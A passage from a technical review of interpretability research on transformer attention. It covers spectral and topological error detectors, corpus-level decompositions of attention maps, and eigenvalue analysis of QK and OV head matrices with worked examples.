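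Combinations of five measures from different layers did much better, with an AUROC of 0.900 for Mistral-7B, 0.875 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.845 for Llama-3.1-8B. The best setting for Mistral-7B detected 82.1% of errors with a precision of 60.5%. In a separate test on financial tasks, where 61.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's calls were wrong, three measures together detected 86.1% of the errors with a precision of 81.0%.

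Four measures in each of 32 layers give 128 candidates, and there are about 265 million ways to combine five of them. A large search can find combinations that fit one sample by chance. Noël describes calibrating the measure, layer and threshold on held-out calls, but the published counts include every error in each sample, so it is unclear whether the scores come from calls that were not used to choose the combinations.

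Both studies call their methods training-free because they fit only the choice of measures and a threshold. Choosing these still requires about 50 labelled examples for proofs and 50 to 100 for tool calls, and the choices do not transfer well between models. When *Geometry of Reason* applied Llama-3.1-8B's threshold to three other models, accuracy fell from 94% to between 49% and 52%.

The direction of the effects varies too. Noël interprets high spectral entropy as a sign of error, while *Geometry of Reason* describes valid proofs as having higher entropy. Even within the proof study, valid proofs have higher entropy in layer 27 of Llama-3.2-3B and lower entropy in layer 25. A calibrated threshold can work in either direction, but these reversals make it hard to say what high entropy means.

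### Attention topology

Topology can summarise a graph without eigenvalues, by recording how the tokens join into groups as weaker and weaker links are allowed. *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (AlMarri, 2026) defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the average of the two attention weights between them. Every token begins as its own group. As the permitted distance grows from 0, links appear from strongest to weakest, and the method records the distance at each of the n − 1 merges in a text of n tokens.

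Halving the link strengths in the eight-token example makes them possible attention weights, with the remaining 0.1 of each row as self-attention. The words then merge into four phrases at a distance of 0.5, the phrases into two sentences at 0.85, and the two sentences with each other at 0.975. There are four merges at the first level, two at the second and one at the third, which matches the number of Laplacian eigenvectors at each level. In this idealised case, the merge distances give much the same hierarchy without eigenvalues.

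AlMarri tested whether these distances help to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones, using CoLA, a collection of examples from the linguistics literature with acceptability judgements. For each of the 144 heads of a BERT model trained on this task, ten numbers summarise the merge distances, including their mean, sum and largest value. AlMarri trained a logistic regression on 8,517 sentences.

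The main comparison uses four simpler statistics per head: how evenly tokens spread their attention, how much they attend to themselves, how large their strongest weight is, and how much the two directions differ. Other controls use only the length of the sentence. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, for which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| Method | 521 sentences from the same sources as the training data | 497 sentences from other sources |
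|---|---|---|
| Topology | 0.585 | 0.438 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| BERT's own classification | 0.599 | 0.545 |
| Length only | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Attention evidently contains information about acceptability, but topology was no better than the simple statistics at extracting it. On the sentences from other sources, topology scored 0.107 lower than BERT (95% interval 0.041 to 0.174). It also scored 0.070 lower than the simple statistics, though the interval for that difference just included zero.

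The length controls scored zero because they classified every sentence as acceptable. The topological features still encode length exactly because, as AlMarri points out, dividing the sum of the merge distances by their mean gives n − 1. A logistic regression cannot perform this division, but a more flexible classifier could, so a low score for a length-only baseline does not prove that a set of features contains no information about length. Symmetrising removes some differences in direction that the simple statistics detect, though this may not be the reason for the lower score.

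The result applies to one English collection and one trained copy of BERT. The scores for topology and the simple statistics come from saved summaries and could not be recalculated, because the underlying predictions were no longer available. Earlier studies that AlMarri cites improved acceptability classification with richer topological features, some of them directed, so topology may do better than it did in this version. Scores also vary with the source of the sentences. BERT's own classification scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.71 across the six sources outside the training data.

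### Detecting an error and explaining a text

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far each head's attention is from an even spread, without using a graph. For a token that can attend to n tokens, this divergence is log n minus the entropy of its attention weights. A logistic regression on these values strongly predicted whether answers were correct and was competitive with existing methods of estimating a model's uncertainty. Given this and the acceptability results, any spectral detector needs to be compared with simple attention statistics on the same texts. If the Laplacian does no better, the comparison gives no evidence that the wider structure of the graph matters.

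Repetition by other groups is also especially important here, because the LapEigvals scores come from the team that devised the method and the two studies of symmetrised graphs share an author. The most useful repetition would compare right and wrong answers from the same model to the same questions, match them for length and format, and choose all layers and measures before looking at the test answers.

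Even a reliable detector would show little about how a text is built. A high-frequency ratio of 0.4, for example, does not identify a phrase. The eigenvectors could link the ratio to particular words, but these detectors either discard them or reduce them to totals.

LapEigvals is a partial exception because each of its eigenvalues belongs to one token. Sorting the eigenvalues discards this link, but a variant could keep it and show which tokens contribute most to a verdict. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* found its signal concentrated on names, numbers and other factual tokens, which suggests that attention can help locate an error as well as detect one. Researchers could test this for LapEigvals by marking the exact words that make an answer wrong and checking whether the eigenvalues of those tokens stand out.

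## Components of attention shared across many texts

Patterns that recur in thousands of texts might reveal more about language than the eigenvectors of any one attention map. To find them, researchers pool attention over a whole corpus and then decompose the result. Bhojanapalli and colleagues pooled it by position, which discards the words. One entry in their table describes how the seventh token of a text attends to the fifth. Vanni and colleagues pooled it by word, which discards the sentences the words came from. One entry in their table describes how much "populus" and "Romanus" attend to each other wherever they occur.

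### Pooling by position

Bhojanapalli and colleagues used texts of 128 tokens. If the vector a is the flattened score matrix of one head for one text, the matrix they decomposed is

C = average of aaᵀ over all texts, layers and heads

If v is an eigenvector of C, scaled to length 1, its eigenvalue is the average of (v · a)², which measures how strongly the pattern v is present in a typical score matrix. The sum of all the eigenvalues is the total energy, and the 200 largest account for over 90% of it.

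A component's energy includes the mean score as well as the variation between texts, because the calculation doesn't subtract the mean. Suppose a pair of positions has a score of 3 in half of the matrices and 5 in the other half. The average square is 17, of which 16 comes from the mean score of 4 and only 1 from the difference between the matrices. A component can therefore have high energy while barely changing from text to text. Bhojanapalli and colleagues got a similar spectrum after subtracting the mean of each row, a step that doesn't change the softmax output. But this subtraction doesn't remove a pattern that all texts share, such as high scores for the previous token.

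Pooling the heads complicates the result further. If each of BERT's 144 heads produced its own fixed score matrix, whatever the text, C would be an average of 144 different terms and have at most 144 nonzero eigenvalues. So 200 components could mostly reflect fixed differences between heads rather than differences between texts. Analyses of single layers, which have only 12 heads each, also found a low rank, with later layers more concentrated than earlier ones. Analyzing each head separately would show how much of the energy depends on the text.

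The low rank comes from training. In a newly initialised model, the top 100 components hold only 35% of the energy, and most of the concentration happens in the first quarter of training. The architecture does not force the rank to be low, since the queries and keys of one layer contain 2 × 128 × 768 = 196,608 numbers for a text of this length. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the top 200 components still hold more than 85% of the energy.

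To compare two collections of score matrices, Bhojanapalli and colleagues took the leading eigenvectors of one collection as the columns of a matrix V and measured the energy they capture in the other:

captured energy = tr(VᵀC′V)

where C′ is the second collection's matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The top 250 eigenvectors of BERT-base captured more than 70% of the energy in BERT-large. Layers of the same model overlapped substantially too, as did different English datasets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is "fundamentally a product of the underlying language structure". A shared preference for certain distances between tokens would produce the same overlap, though, and the eigenvectors themselves favour that explanation.

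### Low rank across texts and low rank in one text

The number of shared components can differ from the rank of any one score matrix. For example, texts of four tokens have score matrices with 16 entries. If a head gives a score of 1 between each token and the one before it, and 0 everywhere else, every text produces the same score matrix. That matrix has rank 3, but C has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

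A different head might give a score of 1 to a single pair of positions, chosen at random for each text. Each score matrix has rank 1, but C has 16 eigenvalues of 1/16, so no pattern matters more than any other. A small number of shared components means that heads reuse a few patterns, though each pattern can still be complicated.

### Shifted diagonals

When the five leading eigenvectors are reshaped back into square matrices, most of them show stripes parallel to the main diagonal. Each stripe corresponds to a fixed distance between the attending token and the attended one, so these eigenvectors describe relative position. For example, the stripe just below the main diagonal connects every token to its predecessor.

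The shared components could hardly have reflected word meaning, because each entry of the pooled matrix corresponds to a pair of positions rather than to kinds of words such as nouns and adjectives. If "old man" occupies positions 2 and 3 in one text and positions 40 and 41 in another, a link from the noun to its adjective falls on entry (3, 2) in the first text and entry (41, 40) in the second. Over a large corpus, these links are spread along the diagonal just below the main one, mixed with every other link from a word to the one before it.

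We should also expect stripes for a mathematical reason. Away from the ends of a text, the scores at positions (7, 5) should have roughly the same statistics as those at (8, 6), because similar words can appear in either place. C therefore stays about the same when all positions shift by one. If this symmetry were exact and the positions wrapped around from the last to the first, we could choose eigenvectors that are either constant along every diagonal or follow a regular wave along it. We therefore learn little about BERT in particular from the presence of diagonals, and more from which distances have strong stripes.

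The same study analysed each row of the score matrix separately. One component dominates in most rows, but the first and last rows, which belong to the markers at the two ends of the text, have a higher rank.

Position is useful enough to save computation. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained BERT models that compute only some of the 128 scores in each row and estimate the rest with a linear formula. The pairs that their selection method chose to compute exactly often lay along shifted diagonals. The best results were:

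| Exact scores per row | Cost of attention | Accuracy at filling in hidden words | Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 100% | 66.0% | 81.6% |
| 32 | 75% | 65.6% | 79.7% |
| 16 | 37.5% | 64.5% | 77.1% |

The estimates are good but not free. Accuracy falls more on the second task, which may depend more on relations between particular words.

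### Position in GPT-style models

No study seems to have repeated the analysis of flattened score matrices on a GPT-style model. The closest work is *Loki* (2024), which decomposes the covariance of each head's keys in 11 language models, using three English datasets. It found that keys consistently occupy fewer dimensions than the head provides. However, keys are only one input to the scores, and this finding does not show which patterns of attention recur.

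Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the diagonals directly in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. They averaged the attention weights along each diagonal for Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each. All three models had heads in which, on average, at least 10% of a token's attention went to the token a fixed distance back, from 0 to 4 positions. Evenly spread attention would average about 0.15% at these distances.

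Cheng and colleagues then replaced the prompts with 500 sequences of random tokens. The stripes persisted, and most of the selected heads kept more than half of their original average. Random tokens have no grammar or topic, so this result is much better evidence than an eigenvector's shape alone that the stripes reflect position.

The explanation lies in the queries and keys. In these heads, at least one of the two is nearly the same for every token, apart from its length. The models add position through rotary embeddings, which rotate parts of each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. If the queries and keys hardly differ between tokens, the attention score (leaving out the constant factor √d) reduces to

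sᵢⱼ ≈ Σₗ Bₗ cos(θₗ(i − j) + φₗ)

where the θₗ are the fixed rotation speeds and Bₗ and φₗ are nearly constant for the head. Only the distance i − j varies, so the score is constant along each diagonal. A stripe appears at a distance where several of the cosines peak together.

Many other heads combine position with content. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, approximated the scores of a Llama model by a sum of three terms:

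sᵢⱼ ≈ a(i − j) + bᵢ + cⱼ

The first term of the approximation depends only on distance, the second only on the attending token and the third only on the attended token. The approximation had a correlation of 0.865 with the real scores, which leaves about a quarter of their variance unexplained. A more flexible version lets both the distance term and the content term depend on the query, and its correlation was 0.947. A version derived from theory reached 0.959.

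This helps explain why diagonals dominate a pooled analysis. The distance term has the same form in every text, so averaging the matrices reinforces it. The term for the attended token follows the words, which change position from text to text, so averaging spreads it over all positions. The second term adds the same amount to a whole row, so it has no effect on the attention map. None of the three terms captures relations between two particular words, which matter most for phrases. Those relations must be in the remaining quarter, which also contains noise and anything else the formula misses.

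One way to look for shared components is to remove the positional part of attention first. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) does this for GPT models trained on artificial languages with known grammars, subtracting from each attention weight the head's average weight at that distance. The remaining attention strongly favours tokens that end a grammatical unit and drops off quickly for the tokens next to them. Attention can therefore reflect grammatical structure even when it also has a strong positional pattern, at least in languages built from strict rules.

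An older measure could identify which heads are worth trying this on. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) computes how far the attention weights of each GPT-2 head deviate from their average over many inputs. A low value suggests that the head's attention depends on position, and a high value suggests that it depends on content.

A positional head can still carry content, because it moves whatever information is in the tokens it attends to. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found that first-layer heads with a broad positional preference produce stable summaries of the surrounding text. Decomposing the attention alone would show only a band of nearby positions.

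### Correspondence analysis

Vanni and colleagues avoid the problem of shifting positions by giving each word its own row and column in a table. They then apply correspondence analysis to the table to find words with similar rows.

Let T be a table of positive or zero numbers, and divide every entry by the total to get shares pᵢⱼ. Let rᵢ be the share of row i and cⱼ the share of column j. If no word preferred any other, pᵢⱼ would equal rᵢcⱼ. Correspondence analysis measures the departure from this expectation,

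Sᵢⱼ = (pᵢⱼ − rᵢcⱼ) / √(rᵢcⱼ)

and computes the singular value decomposition of S. Each squared singular value, an eigenvalue of SSᵀ, gives the amount of departure along one axis, called its inertia. The position of word i on axis k is σₖuᵢₖ/√rᵢ, where σₖ is the singular value and uᵢₖ is the word's entry in the output direction. A two-dimensional map keeps the two axes with the most inertia.

For example, suppose that the summed attention between four words is:

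| | "the" | "a" | "dog" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| "a" | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| "dog" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| "cat" | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Every row sums to 9 and every word has a share of 1/4, so Sᵢⱼ = Tᵢⱼ/9 − 1/4. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue −7/9, and the other two nonzero eigenvalues are both −1/9. Squaring the three eigenvalues gives inertias of 0.605, 0.012 and 0.012, so the first axis accounts for 96% of the total inertia. This axis has "the" and "a" at one end and "dog" and "cat" at the other.

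The strongest links in the table are between the two groups. "The" and "a" are close because both link to the same nouns. The graph Laplacian is used to find groups with strong internal links, so it ranks this split last, with an eigenvalue of 16 against 10 for the alternatives. Correspondence analysis is therefore suited to finding words that can replace each other, and its map can recover grammatical classes without identifying any phrases. The Laplacian is suited to finding words that occur together.

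### The axes in three corpora

The corpora contain about 500,000 words of Emmanuel Macron's speeches, 555,000 words of Cicero and 1.2 million words of Shakespeare. Vanni and colleagues cut them into overlapping texts of 20 words and collected the attention from the same texts that they had used for training. For words A and B, the table entry is

T(A, B) = Σ ½(α(A, B) + α(B, A))

where the sum runs over all the texts, and α(A, B) is the attention weight from A to B in each text. Before mapping the most frequent words, they removed about five outliers, such as "Monsieur" and "Madame", that distorted the result.

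The main axis of the French map separates pronouns and auxiliaries from political topics. Verbs such as "pouvoir" lie with the pronouns, while a few infinitives, such as "protéger", lie with the topics. The second axis sets determiners apart, and a third separates first-person from third-person speech. Vanni and Mayaffre (2026) had already reported this last contrast in *Explore Political Discourse with Transformers. Emergent Paradigmatic and Syntagmatic Representations*.

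One axis of the Latin map separates prepositions from pronouns and possessives, and the other separates nominal phrases from verbal ones. Forms of "populus Romanus" lie near the nominal end, and expressions such as "fieri non potest" ("it cannot happen") lie near the verbal end. The pair "non solum … uerum etiam" ("not only … but also") is also near the verbal end, although other words usually separate its two halves. The English map has pronouns and determiners opposite nouns and verbs, and it contains few fixed expressions.

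Vanni and colleagues suggest that the French and Latin models memorised some fixed phrases, while the larger English corpus led to more general learning. If so, some of the expressions on the map reflect overfitting. A simple way to test this would be to collect attention from texts outside the training set.

The study describes the table as triangular, with zeros on the diagonal and in the lower half. If the correspondence analysis used the table in that form, each word's row contained only its links to words later in the list, so reordering the list could move words on the map. Filling in both halves, as in the example above, avoids this.

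### How frequency enters the sum

From the high correlations between summed attention and counts of word pairs, Vanni and colleagues conclude that attention mostly captures how often words occur together. For each window size, the correlations were:

| Words counted on each side | French | Latin | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
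| 5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

However, the sum depends on frequency by construction. It can be written as

T(A, B) = n(A, B) × m(A, B)

where n is the number of times the two words appear in the same text and m is the average attention per occurrence. If m were the same for every pair, T would be exactly proportional to n, and the correlation with n would be 1. A model that had learned nothing about words could achieve this.

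A high correlation is possible even if the model gives rare pairs much more attention. Consider four pairs with invented numbers:

| Pair | Occurrences | Average attention | Summed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of the" | 1,000 | 0.04 | 40 |
| "my lord" | 400 | 0.06 | 24 |
| "good night" | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| "wedding ring" | 20 | 0.30 | 6 |

In this example, the number of occurrences has a correlation of 0.99 with summed attention but −0.69 with average attention. Average attention therefore tends to fall as occurrences increase, so using only the sums would give a misleading picture of how attention relates to frequency.

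The top row of the correlation table suggests the same problem. The models see only 20 words at a time, so words 20 or more positions apart can't attend to each other. Those distances make up 21 of the 40 counted on each side in the widest window, yet the correlations are above 0.80. This is probably because common words often occur together at any distance, which raises both the counts and the sums.

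The higher correlations for narrow windows could also be partly built in. Vanni and colleagues take them as a sign that short-range relations matter most for predicting the next word. But suppose that attention is spread evenly under the causal mask, so that the token at position i gives 1/i to each visible token, and that the 20-word window moves forward one word at a time. Two words at distance d then appear together in several windows, and their attention weights add up to

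1/(d + 1) + 1/(d + 2) + … + 1/20

This value is 2.60 for neighbouring words, 1.31 for words five apart and 0.67 for words ten apart. It falls with distance because nearby words share more windows, and more of those windows place them near the beginning, where each token has few others to attend to. About 57% of all attention between different tokens falls within five words, even though the model gives nearby words no extra weight.

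Correspondence analysis corrects for part of the problem. Subtracting rᵢcⱼ removes the effect of a word being common, but not the effect of two words occurring together unusually often. If attention were spread evenly, the map would be a correspondence analysis of distance-weighted word counts. Vanni and colleagues report that maps based on ordinary counts look similar to those based on attention, so the grammatical axes may also come from the counts.

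### Mean attention per occurrence

Vanni and colleagues do not report m(A, B), the average attention per occurrence, which is the control that would separate the two explanations. If m still correlated strongly with n, the models would really be giving more attention to frequent pairs. If the correlation disappeared, the published figures would mostly reflect the number of terms in each sum.

Even spreading favours nearby words, so a better version divides the summed attention by the sum that even spreading would give for the same occurrences. A ratio of 1 means a pair receives no more attention than its positions alone would produce. Averages for rare pairs are noisy, so the test also needs a minimum number of occurrences. Another easy check would be to repeat the original calculation with an untrained copy of the model, whose attention can't reflect anything learned from the corpus.

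Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, make this separation for larger models. For words s and t, they write

P(s, t) = W(s, t) × Pr(t is in the context of s)

P is the average attention from s to t over all contexts of s, with the attention counted as zero in contexts without t. W is the average over only the contexts that contain t. Like T, P grows with the number of times the words occur together. W is close to the control proposed here, but if t occurs more than once in a context, W adds up the attention to all its copies.

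At the start of training, W is nearly flat in three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. A head's attention per occurrence varies by a factor of only about 1.5 across words, so the total attention a word receives is roughly proportional to how often it appears. By the end of training, the variation exceeds a factor of 20. In a trained model of this kind, average attention per occurrence clearly contains information that word counts lack. It is unknown whether the same is true of the much smaller models trained on Macron, Cicero and Shakespeare.

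Adler and colleagues also tested whether counts can replace attention. They predicted the average vector of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at every layer, starting from the input vectors and using P in place of the model's own attention maps. They then replaced P with a table of how often words occur within five positions of each other. Agreement with the true vectors, measured as cosine similarity after centring and averaged over layers, was:

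| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention, P | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Counts of nearby words | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| No surrounding words | 0.797 | 0.686 |
| The same average attention for every attending word | 0.786 | 0.682 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that counts reproduce much of the effect of average attention, but this looks less impressive when compared with using no surrounding words. By that comparison, counts provide about a third of the improvement that measured attention provides in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma-2. Giving every attending word the same weights removes the improvement entirely (last row), so the benefit depends on which word attends to which.

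These results come from P, which still includes pair frequency (how often two words occur together). Replacing T with W, or with the ratio to evenly spread attention, would make the search for word classes and fixed expressions fairer. If determiners still separated from nouns on the resulting map, pair frequency could not explain the separation.

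## Eigenvalues of a head's weights and the word relations they encode

Averages over a corpus describe how a head behaved on the words in that corpus. The head's weights determine this behavior, so we can use its QK and OV matrices to calculate how strongly it would link any two words in the vocabulary, and what it would pass from one to the other, without running the model on any text.

### The token-to-token matrix

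By itself, the OV matrix turns one residual stream vector into another, and its rows and columns don't correspond to words. Elhage and colleagues therefore attach the vocabulary at both ends. The embedding matrix W_E contains the vector that each token starts with. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at the end of the model into logits, one number per vocabulary token, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Multiplying the three matrices gives

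M = W_U W_OV W_E

Each column of M corresponds to an attended token and each row to a possible next token. Each entry is the amount the head adds to the logit of the row's token when all its attention is on the column's token.

Suppose that the vocabulary has only four words, and that the head passes on whether a noun is singular or plural:

| Change in the logit of | Attending to "cats" | Attending to "dogs" | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" |
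|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cats" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "dogs" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "cat" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| "dog" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The only nonzero eigenvalue is 4, and its eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1). Elhage and colleagues interpret such an eigenvector as two opposed sets of tokens, here plurals and singulars. Attending to a token in one set raises the logits of that set and lowers those of the other.

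The input and output of M are the same list of words, so a positive eigenvalue means that the head returns a pattern of words as it received it. A head that copies every word literally has an M close to a positive multiple of the identity matrix, and all its eigenvalues are positive. But the head in the table also has no negative eigenvalue, even though attending to "cats" raises "dogs" as much as "cats". Positive eigenvalues therefore suggest copying in a broad sense, and only the eigenvectors show what the head copies. In models slightly larger than the ones they analysed, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

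### The copying score

To summarise a head in one number, Elhage and colleagues compare the sum of the eigenvalues with the sum of their absolute values:

copying score = Σ λᵢ / Σ |λᵢ|

The score is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so *An induction head in disguise*, a later search for a copying head, adds up only the real parts. For the eigenvalues 4, −1 and 1 ± i, the score is 5/7.83, or 0.64. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so its score is usually close to 0. The numerator equals the sum of M's diagonal entries, which is the total effect tokens have on their own logits.

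With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M is far too large for an ordinary eigenvalue calculation. But M is a product of two thin matrices, A = W_U W_O and B = W_V W_E, and the products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If ABv = λv, then

BA(Bv) = B(ABv) = λ(Bv)

so Bv is an eigenvector of BA with the same eigenvalue. (Bv can't be zero, because λv would then be zero too.) For a head of width 64, BA has 64 rows and 64 columns, or 4,096 entries instead of 2.5 billion. If w is an eigenvector of the small matrix, Aw is the corresponding eigenvector over the whole vocabulary, so the word lists are easy to recover as well.

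The shortcut does not work for singular values. If A is the column (1, 2) and B is the row (3, 1), then AB has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and its only nonzero eigenvalue is 5. BA is the single number 5, so its eigenvalue and singular value are both 5, but the nonzero singular value of AB is about 7.07. Elhage and colleagues later reported that their software had used this shortcut when it measured how strongly heads in different layers interact. The corrected diagram showed more interaction than they had first described.

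By the copying score, 10 of the 12 heads in a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers copy to a significant degree. Inspecting the largest entries of M gave the same result. In a model with two layers, Elhage and colleagues used the same kind of score to test their account of induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's logit. After "Harry Potter … Harry", for example, it raises the logit of "Potter". This requires an OV matrix that copies and a query-key calculation that matches identical tokens. All the induction heads scored near the positive extreme on both. Elhage and colleagues had chosen these heads because each interacts strongly with a head in the layer below, which did not guarantee high scores, since a strong interaction could equally have had negative eigenvalues.

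High scores still don't prove that a head copies, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, because eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. For example, a vocabulary of two words might have this matrix:

| Change in the logit of | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 4 | 3 |
| "dog" | −2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. Yet the head raises the logit of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" whichever of the two it attends to. The eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), are only 11 degrees apart, and the vector for "dog" alone is a difference between large multiples of them. Checking the diagonal of M, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, is therefore a useful addition to the copying score.

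Methods that look for literal copying can also miss heads that help a model answer from the meaning of a passage. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that existing detectors score a head highly when the token it attends to is the token the model then produces. Their method instead scores the head's contribution to the logits, which depends on the OV matrix.

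### Phrases in one head

The QK and OV matrices each relate two words at a time, so a single head can encode a three-word phrase only as two separate pairs. To predict "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" to "keep", and attending to "keep" makes "mind" more likely. If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", attending to "keep" must make "bay" more likely too. Elhage and colleagues note that the head then also favours "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

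The eigenvectors of M contain only the second half of the phrase. "Mind" and "bay" could end up in one set because both follow "keep", but the eigenvectors don't include the prepositions. Other heads and later layers can correct the error, which is one reason to be cautious about finding phrases in the weights of any one head.

### Antonyms and negative eigenvalues

A negative eigenvalue means that the head reverses a pattern of words. For example, a head that swaps "hot" and "cold" has a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 and stands for temperature, which the two words share and the head keeps. The eigenvector (1, −1) has eigenvalue −1 and stands for the contrast between the words, which the head reverses. The copying score is 0, the same as for a typical random matrix, so it doesn't show the reversal that the individual eigenvalues show.

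A study of antonym heads looked for this behaviour in 13 models with 70 million to about 3 billion parameters. It used 54 pairs of opposites, such as "true" and "false", and passed each word's vector through every head's OV matrix and the unembedding. A head's score was the share of the 108 words for which the antonym received the highest logit of any word on the list. Random guessing would score about 1%. The best head in Pythia-1B scored a little over 60%, and some of its errors were reasonable, such as matching "loud" with "soft" when the list paired it with "quiet".

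On visual inspection, 11 of the 13 models appeared to have at least one antonym head. The best heads in the two smallest Pythia models instead raised the logits of every word in the same category, synonyms and antonyms alike. One head in Pythia-2.8B raised the logits of antonyms and lowered the logit of the word it attended to.

In nearly all the best antonym heads, the OV eigenvalues with the largest absolute values were negative and nearly real. Random heads did not show this pattern, nor did a category head in Pythia-1B. In the Pythia-1B antonym head, these eigenvalues had absolute values near 1, so the head seems to reverse some directions without stretching them much.

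To find out whether the models use these heads, the study gave four models a list of antonym pairs and measured how well they predicted the second word of each pair. It then removed one head at a time by replacing its output with its average output. Removing the best antonym head usually made the predictions much worse, and in two of the four models it made them worse than removing any other head did. So the weights help to find heads that matter for antonyms.

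The link to the eigenvalues is weaker. The study decomposed the OV matrix itself, while Elhage and colleagues decomposed the token-to-token matrix. By the AB = BA rule, the nonzero eigenvalues of the two are those of

W_V W_O and W_V (W_E W_U) W_O

They agree only if the part in brackets behaves like the identity, and a model need not represent an incoming word and a predicted word in the same way. A negative eigenvalue of the OV matrix reverses a direction in the residual stream, but this does not necessarily reverse meaning. The study's attempts to isolate and manipulate the reversed directions were inconclusive, possibly because antonym heads also translate between the two representations.

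Negative eigenvalues have other possible uses. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative OV eigenvalues that mostly attend to the current token, and suggested that these heads delete information from the residual stream by adding its negative. Other heads suppress copying by lowering the logit of whatever token they attend to. Campregher and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies* that heads that promote factual answers do so by suppressing copying in general, so strengthening them can also suppress correct facts. A head that only suppresses has an M close to a negative multiple of the identity and a copying score of −1. An antonym head, at least in the simple example, also needs positive eigenvalues to preserve the category, so the full list of eigenvalues is more useful than the sign of the largest.

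### Two parts of the QK matrix

The QK matrix takes two token vectors and returns a score, so its eigenvalues don't describe anything that the head copies. They are easier to interpret after splitting the matrix into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part T:

S = ½(W_QK + W_QKᵀ) and T = ½(W_QK − W_QKᵀ)

Swapping two tokens leaves their score under S unchanged and reverses the sign of their score under T. For example, if "man" scores 5 with "old" and "old" scores 1 with "man", the symmetric part, S, contributes 3 to both scores, and the antisymmetric part, T, contributes 2 to the first and −2 to the second. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) states that the symmetric part controls how much two tokens attend to each other and the antisymmetric part controls the direction of the difference.

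In a GPT-style model, the causal mask leaves one of the two scores unused in any given text. The antisymmetric part still makes the link depend on which word comes first. In the example, the score is 5 in "the old man" but only 1 if "man" comes before "old".

A token's score with itself depends on S alone. The number xᵀTx is equal to its own transpose, xᵀTᵀx, which is −xᵀTx, and only zero is equal to its own negative. If the eigenvectors of S are pₖ, with eigenvalues λₖ, the self-score is therefore

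xᵀW_QK x = Σ λₖ (pₖ · x)²

leaving out the constant factor √d. The squares are never negative, so each eigenvalue with a negative sign can only lower a token's score with itself. For two different tokens x and y, the squares become products (pₖ · x)(pₖ · y). If the two tokens have opposite signs along pₖ, a negative eigenvalue raises their score.

### A head that avoids the current word

Head L1H5 of small GPT-2 (layer 1, head 5, counting from 0) seems to use this effect. It links "cat" to "dog" but not "cat" to itself, and it also avoids earlier copies of the current word. It links words in other categories too, such as days of the week. If a text has no other word from the category, the head attends to the marker at the beginning.

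A small example shows how one matrix can do both. Give each word two coordinates, one for its category and one for what distinguishes it within the category: "cat" is (2, 1), "dog" is (2, −1) and "red" is (−2, 1). Let S have the eigenvalue 1 for the first coordinate and −3 for the second. The score of "cat" with "dog" is then 1 × 2 × 2 + (−3) × 1 × (−1) = 7, while the score of "cat" with itself is 4 − 3 = 1. Multiplying the negative eigenvalue by different factors gives:

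| Factor | "cat" with itself | "cat" with "dog" | "cat" with "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.7 | 7.3 | −7.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | −7 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| −0.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Without the negative eigenvalue, "cat" no longer attends more to "dog" than to itself. Reversing the eigenvalue's sign makes "cat" attend more to itself than to "dog". Both animal words stay far from "red" throughout.

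The original analysis of L1H5 tested which earlier parts of GPT-2 the head relies on by replacing each part's output with its average. The head relied on the token embeddings and the first feed-forward layer, and hardly at all on position or the first attention layer. One processed vector per token was therefore enough to score every pair of tokens in the vocabulary with the QK matrix, without using any text.

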